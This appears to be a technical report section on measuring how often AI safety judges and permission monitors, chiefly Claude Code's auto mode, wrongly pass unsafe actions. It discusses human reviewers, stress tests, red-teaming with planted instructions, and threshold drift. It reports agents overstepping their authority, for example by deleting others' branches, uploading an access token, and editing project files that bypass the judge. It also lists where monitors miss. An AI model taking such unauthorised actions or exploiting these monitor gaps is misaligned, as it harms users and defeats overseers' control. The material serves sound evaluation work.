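Matching the observed error fails here for the same reason as with a single judge. The valid method needs more than twice as many calls to keep its margin, and in a third of the splits it could not certify any threshold. The accuracy target also counts both types of error equally, but a safety designer could apply the same test to errors on unsafe items only.

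#### When a second look adds something

A second stage is most useful when it has information the first stage lacked. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* describes a method that searches the web when the judge has low confidence in a verdict made from memory. With at most 20% of verdicts allowed to be wrong, searching raised the share of answers that got a verdict from 7% to 82% for one judge on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions. For another judge on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the share rose from 40% to 85%.

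Badshah and colleagues credit the retrieved evidence, but their own controls suggest it is only part of the explanation. The table shows the share of HotpotQA answers on which Qwen3-8B gave a verdict under the same 20% limit.

| Stage two | Answers that get a verdict |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The judge checks its own verdict | 7% |
| Search prompt with no results in it | 57% |
| Search prompt with real results | 74% |

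Asking the judge to check itself barely helped, so a second look isn't enough on its own. But the search prompt produced most of the gain even without search results. Designers should therefore test whether a different prompt does nearly as well before building a more elaborate second stage.

Choosing two thresholds together can also reduce the share of cases that get a verdict. With a Bonferroni correction for all the pairs that Badshah and colleagues tried, that share fell at the 20% limit from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open, and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The correction is very cautious because neighbouring pairs of thresholds give nearly the same verdicts. A designer can avoid most of this loss by listing a few pairs in advance, or by fixing stage one and calibrating only stage two.

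#### Reviewing the answer instead of the request

A cascade can also judge the request first, then judge the answer if the request is borderline. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested this with Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability instead of text. The test used Jev to guard a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 720 harmful and 250 safe prompts.

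Cognetti and Krishnamachari's single gate blocked prompts with a risk score of at least 0.5. The tiered version blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and let through those that scored below 0.3. For prompts in between, the chatbot wrote an answer and Jev scored the answer without seeing the prompt. They then retuned both versions to refuse 4% of safe prompts.

| Policy | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Prompts needing answer review |
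|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Single gate | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Tiered | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Single gate, retuned | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Tiered, retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The original tiered version refuses fewer safe prompts but answers more harmful ones. The retuned single gate refuses just as few safe prompts, answers fewer harmful ones than the original tiered version and needs no second stage. The retuned tiered version does slightly better still, but its thresholds were chosen on the same prompts used to test it. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the single gate and the tiered version both answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14% of safe ones, and the tiered version never used its answer review.

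The review was weak, stopping only 7 of the 36 answers to harmful prompts that it saw. In total, the original tiered version answered 40 harmful prompts, 29 after review and 11 without it. One prompt that asked where to find people to shoot scored 0.78, but its answer scored 0.01. Some of the released answers may have been harmless, since a manual check of 40 unfiltered answers to harmful prompts found that 6 were safe. Even so, a reviewer that sees the answer without the question lacks evidence that stage one had. A larger chatbot might also give more useful answers to harmful requests, which would make a weak review more dangerous.

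### Counting the reviewers' mistakes

The same arithmetic applies when people do the reviewing. Let e be the share of unsafe items that the judge escalates and m the share of those that reviewers approve. Then

end-to-end false-pass rate = (judge's false-pass rate) + e × m.

In the example with α and β both at 1% and d = 3, the judge passes 1% of unsafe outputs, blocks 75% and escalates 24%. If reviewers miss 10% of the unsafe outputs they receive, the end-to-end rate is 1% + 24% × 10% = 3.4%, and users would receive 17 of the 500 unsafe outputs in the stream. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, as paid testers did in a study for Anthropic, the rate is about 22%, and users would receive 109.

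| Limit on the judge, α | Safe outputs to review | End-to-end rate if reviewers miss 10% | End-to-end rate if they miss 86.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,730 | 7.0% | 22% |
| 1% | 23,906 | 3.4% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 52,332 | 2.6% | 22% |

A stricter α adds tens of thousands of reviews. If the reviewers are poor, it prevents almost no unsafe approvals, because they approve most of the unsafe outputs that the judge would otherwise have approved. It helps if the reviewers are good, but at 30 seconds a case, the 24,000 reviews for α = 1% already take 200 hours.

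A designer can also work backwards from a target end-to-end rate. For a target of 5%, with this judge and α at 1%, m can be at most (5 − 1)/24, or about 17%, so reviewers have to catch at least 83% of the unsafe outputs they see. The designer has to measure m on escalated items, because these were difficult for the judge and reviewers who catch 90% of obvious violations may do worse on them.

Letting people overturn blocks can cause more false passes. If reviewers also checked every output the judge blocked and released a tenth of the unsafe ones, the end-to-end rate would rise by 7.5 percentage points (75% × 10%), from 3.4% to 10.9%.

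### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The 13.6% comes from an experiment that Anthropic paid for and published when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

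The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode judged the same commands and blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports both totals and the number of commands that only one side caught, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
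| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that if auto mode and the testers both had to approve a command, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would get through, or 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for auto mode alone. The testers would add little because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. If instead the testers could overrule any of auto mode's blocks, 916 dangerous commands would get through, or 87%.

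Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. If reviewers of escalated outputs tire in the same way, a stricter α could raise the end-to-end rate. The rate would be 21.6% at α = 5% with reviewers who catch 17%, and 23.8% at α = 0.1% with a queue almost seven times as long and reviewers who catch 5%.

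The 13.6% figure may not hold for human review in general. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the result supports a decision it was announcing. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, not how many harmless ones each side would have stopped. Finally, the testers were approving routine prompts in the middle of a task. Someone whose job is to review cases that a judge has singled out would probably catch more.

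Still, there is evidence that real users are not much more careful. They approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, though most of those are presumably harmless. People reviewing a judge's abstentions could also get used to approving almost everything, since only 1 in 200 of the escalated outputs is unsafe in the example with α at 1%. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommended manual review of such changes when it made auto mode the default.

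How a system asks for approval may matter as much as who answers. When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan instead of a single command, they reject 39% of the plans. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. If reviewers have limited time, a designer could therefore ask them about fewer, larger decisions and let the judge block the remaining doubtful actions so that the agent can look for another way.

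## Checking the false-pass rate of a judge in use

Once a judge is in use, new items may stop resembling the calibration set, so the designer has to check that the judge still passes no more than a share α of unsafe items. False passes are harder to find than false blocks. Users complain about false blocks, and reviewers can read everything the judge blocked, but false passes are mixed in with a far larger number of correct approvals.

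### Sampling approved items

The obvious audit is to have people label a random sample of the outputs the judge passed. In the example stream of 100,000 outputs, a judge with a 5% error rate on both safe and unsafe outputs passes 94,550, of which 25 (about one in 3,800) are unsafe. Reviewers who read a random 1,000 of the passed outputs would find no unsafe ones 77% of the time.

If reviewers find no unsafe outputs in the sample of passes, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 0.3% of all passes are unsafe, which could still be 283 outputs. Suppose they also checked the blocked outputs and found 475 unsafe. The false-pass rate could then be as high as 283/(283 + 475), or 37%. To lower this bound to 10%, reviewers would have to read about 5,400 passes without finding an unsafe one. A judge with a true false-pass rate of 5% would still fail that test three times out of four.

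### Planted items, targeted samples and incident reports

The designer can instead plant known unsafe items in the traffic and count how many pass. Planting 100 is possible in a week, while finding that many in the example stream would take about 20,000 labels. Planted items also go through the whole system, so they reveal exemptions and software faults that a test of the judge alone would miss. If the judge passes a planted action, the system must stop it from running.

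Planting unsafe items works well for detecting a change in the judge's false-pass rate. Suppose the designer plants 100 unsafe items a week and investigates whenever 10 or more pass. If the true rate is 5%, this rule gives a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the rate rises to 15%, the rule catches the rise within a week 94% of the time. But the result covers only the kinds of items that someone thought to plant.

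Reviewers can also sample more heavily from the passes with the highest risk scores. Suppose 4,550 passes score just below the threshold and include 20 of the 25 unsafe outputs, while the other 90,000 include 5. If reviewers label 1,000 from each group, they can expect to find four or five unsafe outputs. A random sample of 2,000 passes would most likely contain none.

The auditor then has to correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each output by the inverse of its chance of selection. An unsafe output from the high-scoring group counts as 4.55 outputs, and one from the low-scoring group counts as 90. Without the weights, the audit would overstate the unsafe share of passes about eightfold. Targeted sampling finds errors near the threshold but can't rule out unsafe outputs that the judge scores low. Even if none of the 1,000 labeled outputs from the low-scoring group are unsafe, the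 group could still contain up to 269 unsafe outputs.

Anthropic compared Claude Code's auto mode with manual approval by users in a targeted review of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

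Both figures are calculated over flagged sessions rather than unsafe actions, so neither is a false-pass rate. Extending them to all sessions would also require a sample of the unflagged ones. The comparison favours auto mode, but people who choose auto mode may give the agent different work.

Incident reports reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's internal log includes incidents in which one agent deleted remote code branches after misinterpreting an instruction and another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. Each confirmed incident provides a new test case and raises the lower bound on the false-pass rate. For example, if three of 500 unsafe outputs are confirmed incidents, the rate is at least 0.6%. Reports can't provide an upper bound, because people don't notice or report every failure.

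### What 52 cases can show

Anthropic measured auto mode's 17% false-pass rate on 52 real unauthorised actions but doesn't report the number of misses. The number was probably nine, the only whole number out of 52 that rounds to 17%. This is uncertain because the 6.6% reported for the first stage matches no whole number out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

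For 9 misses in 52 cases, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true rate runs from about 8% to 30%. If the true rate were 8%, nine or more misses would occur about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 30%, nine or fewer would occur about as often. Even zero misses in 52 cases would show only that the rate is below 5.6%, with 95% confidence.

This interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The judge may also be more likely to miss those. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this test set, which tends to make the measured false-pass rate too low. The true rate is therefore probably more likely to be above 17% than below it.

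Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere, with an interval of about 4.3% to 7.3%. The larger sample makes this interval narrower than the one for real unauthorised actions. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the miss rates. Most of the real misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging the user's consent, which is probably less of a problem when an agent sends private data to an unknown server. Another 10,000 synthetic cases would narrow the interval around 5.7% but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate for real unauthorised actions, which is a different quantity.

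Publishing the counts would let readers work this out. *CertClaim* (2026), which tests whether coding services run the AI model they claim, reports the number of cases and a 95% interval with its error rates. One detector had a false-positive rate of 14.3% on 42 cases, with an interval of 5.4% to 28.5%. Another had no false positives on 42 cases, but its interval still reached 8.4%.

### An independent stress test

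In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, which made the user's aim clear but not exactly what the agent was allowed to change. The 128 prompts covered four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling jobs, restarting services, cleaning up stored files and deleting code branches. The prompts varied in how precisely the user specified the target, how much the action could affect and how much was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work in a simulated environment and took 253 actions that changed something.

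To establish which actions were unsafe, the researchers listed what the agent was and wasn't allowed to change for each prompt, and Claude Opus compared every action with the list. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with Opus on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall false-pass rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. But if people disagreed with Opus equally often on the other 203 actions, about 24 more labels would be in dispute.

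The counts below follow from the rates and totals in the paper.

| | Unsafe, passed | Unsafe, blocked | Safe, passed | Safe, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Actions the judge reviewed | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| All actions | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

Overall, 115 of the 142 unsafe actions passed, or 81.0%, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Auto mode doesn't review file edits inside the project, so all 51 unsafe edits passed. The agent often made such edits when the command it expected was unavailable, for example by changing the file that recorded which items existed. The judge passed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review, or 70.3%.

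Both denominators are legitimate, since 81.0% is the rate for the whole permission system and 70.3% is the rate for the judge. Anthropic's 17% covers the judge's two stages, so 70.3% is the closer comparison. The unreviewed edits account for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between 17% and 81.0%, and the other 53 come mainly from the choice of cases.

A person had recognised Anthropic's 52 actions as going too far. Many of the actions in the stress test looked routine and were wrong only because the target belonged to someone else. Without the agent's tool output, auto mode's judge often can't check who owns a branch or a job. It rarely flagged the deletion of a single, precisely named branch belonging to another person, but it did scrutinise bulk deletions. Ji and colleagues caution that differences between the tasks partly explain this pattern.

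They also warn against applying their result to ordinary traffic. A real deployment will contain a mix of cases. If a tenth of its unsafe actions resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the false-pass rate would be about 23% (0.1 × 81% + 0.9 × 17%).

The measured false-pass rate also depends on how researchers present a case to the judge. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for AI agents, used an instruction in the system prompt to make Claude Code propose particular actions. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, Claude Code's auto mode allowed every action, presumably because it treated the message as the user's consent. The agent also never proposed some of the actions, so *Ajar* tested auto mode on fewer cases than the other defences.

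### Red-teaming auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Across the shared attacks and a separate set that Apollo had withheld, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published only the rates, not the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

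The withheld attacks are better evidence because Anthropic couldn't tune the judge on them. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of this set, the new version's miss rate would be 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 7.8%. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, and its announcement doesn't include a new result for the 52 real actions.

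The same announcement reports a test of the agent and its safeguards together. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with malicious instructions planted in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But the agents rarely carried out the attacks even without auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded on average, which is fewer than one success in 720 attempts. The result is therefore reassuring for users but provides almost no evidence about the judge's false-pass rate.

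Published false-pass rates for auto mode now range from 5.7% to 81.0%. The table includes the rate from Anthropic's study with paid testers.

| Test | Unsafe cases | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | Not published | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real unauthorised actions | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions | 91 | 70.3% |
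| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |

### Estimating the unsafe share from the judge's flags

A designer who wants to know how many outputs are unsafe can't simply count the judge's flags. With f for the false-pass rate, b for the false-block rate and π for prevalence,

share flagged = b + (1 − f − b) π,

which rearranges to

π = (share flagged − b) / (1 − f − b).

The example judge flags 5.45% of outputs. Its error rates are both 5%, so the estimate is (5.45% − 5%)/0.90, or 0.5%, which is correct. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. It works poorly when unsafe outputs are rare, because a small mistake in b changes the answer completely:

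| Assumed f | Assumed b | Estimated unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.53% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 1.05% |
| 5% | 5.5% | −0.06% |

If the designer estimates b from 2,000 safe outputs, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, as large as the prevalence of unsafe outputs. If people instead label 2,000 random outputs and count the unsafe ones, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is 0.16 points.

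A designer can also estimate the true share of cases by multiplying the share flagged by the fraction of flags that are correct, then dividing by the fraction of true cases that the judge catches. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a model classifier flagged 16.6% of the security rules that developers write for coding agents as rules a built-in permission setting could enforce. Two people labelled a sample of 180 items, which the researchers weighted to match the full collection. The classifier had caught every true case, but only 35% of its flags were correct, so the true share is probably around 6%.

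The flag rate can't be used to check the false-pass rate. The example judge would still flag 5.45% of outputs if 0.9% were unsafe and it missed 45% of them, but it would pass 405 unsafe outputs instead of 25.

#### *Noisy but Valid*

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. The failure rate here is the share of the model's outputs that are unsafe, before any judge blocks them. The test has four steps:

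1. People label a small sample of outputs, and the designer estimates f and b from it.
2. The designer calculates what share the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the limit.
3. The designer subtracts a margin for sampling error in f, b and the flag rate.
4. The judge reviews a large set. The model passes the test if the share flagged is below the result of step 3.

Suppose the limit on a model's failure rate is 1%, and people find 10 unsafe outputs in a sample of 2,000. The judge misses one of the 10 and wrongly flags 100 of the 1,990 safe outputs. At these error rates, it would flag about 5.9% of outputs from a model exactly at the limit, and the margin at 95% confidence lowers the cut-off for passing to 5.1%. The judge flags 5.45% of the full stream, so the model fails the test although its true failure rate is 0.5%. The model would have passed on the human labels alone,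 because 10 unsafe outputs in 2,000 give an upper bound of 0.85%.

Feng and colleagues derive when adding the judge makes the test more powerful than using human labels alone. With a 1% limit, a prevalence of 0.5% and a false-pass rate of 5%, the false-block rate would have to be below about 0.36% for the judge to help. The method is more useful when failures are common. One of their simulations used a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs.

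The theorem limits the chance of wrongly certifying a model to the chosen level plus terms that shrink as the samples grow, although the paper describes its guarantee as holding for finite samples. One of those terms depends on the number of unsafe items that people labelled, which was only 10 in the example. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial bounds as a remedy.

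#### Constrained maximum likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. The method chooses the three values that make the human labels and the judge's verdicts most probable, but keeps each error rate within a range computed from the human labels. This prevents a small sample from producing implausible error rates. A second version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate rates for each group.

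The first version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods, and the second by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. But the method gives an estimate, not a guaranteed limit. If the designer fixes the judge's error rates at wrong values, the resulting bias remains no matter how much data the judge reviews. Shen and colleagues also did not extend their theory to the ranges they use in practice. The method is therefore suitable for tracking a failure rate over time, but not for certifying that the rate is below a limit.

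### Changes that make a threshold invalid

A threshold is specific to one judge, prompt, policy and population of unsafe items. The table lists common changes to these and how a designer might notice each one.

| Change | What goes wrong | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model | The same items receive different scores | A rerun puts a different number of stored unsafe items below the threshold |
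| New prompt | Scores and their order can both change | The same rerun gives a different ranking |
| New policy | Some items that were safe become unsafe, or the reverse | Reviewers change the labels of stored items when they apply the new policy |
| Users adapt | New unsafe items score lower than the old ones | Recent attacks pass more often than stored ones, or users reword blocked requests until they pass |

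After a change of model or prompt, the designer can rescore the stored unsafe items and compute a new threshold, as long as nobody used those items to choose the new version. Prompt changes need this check too, because both of a judge's error rates changed when Feng and colleagues tried three prompt set-ups for judging toxic comments. The designer needs new labels when the policy changes and new examples when users adapt. Rerunning the stored items on a schedule is also sensible, in case a provider updates a model without changing its name.

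A threshold can also fail when the judge stays the same but its tasks change. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a monitor for AI agents calibrated on 100 cases to keep false alarms below 10%. On new tasks, it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the new cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, the chance of that many false alarms would have been only 0.17%. A designer can make the same calculation for the number of planted unsafe items that a judge passes.

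### What a published claim should include

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* argues that a claim about a monitor is incomplete until it fixes eight things, including what the monitor predicts, when it does so, what counts as one case and how the designer set the threshold. For a safety judge's false-pass rate, a reader needs to know:

- the number of unsafe items and the number that passed, with a confidence interval, or α and δ if the claim is a guarantee
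- where the unsafe items came from, how many independent groups they form, and whether anyone used them to tune the judge
- who decided that they were unsafe, and how often the labellers disagreed
- whether one case is an action, a conversation or a whole task, and how the count treats retries
- which items bypass the judge, and how the count treats abstentions and unreadable verdicts
- the versions of the model, prompt and policy, the threshold, and the date of the test
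- the false-block rate and the abstention rate at the same threshold

A short paragraph can report all of this, as in this example of what a claim for an imaginary judge might say: "In September, with its model, prompt, policy and threshold already fixed, the judge passed 12 of 500 unsafe agent actions, or 2.4%. The true rate for such actions is below 4% with 95% confidence. The actions came from 500 separate incidents and red-team exercises, and nobody used them for tuning. Two reviewers labelled each action and disagreed on 15. Retries count as separate actions, and abstentions do not count as passes. At the same threshold, the judge blocked 1% of safe actions and abstained on 24%. Edits to project files bypass the judge, so these figures exclude them."
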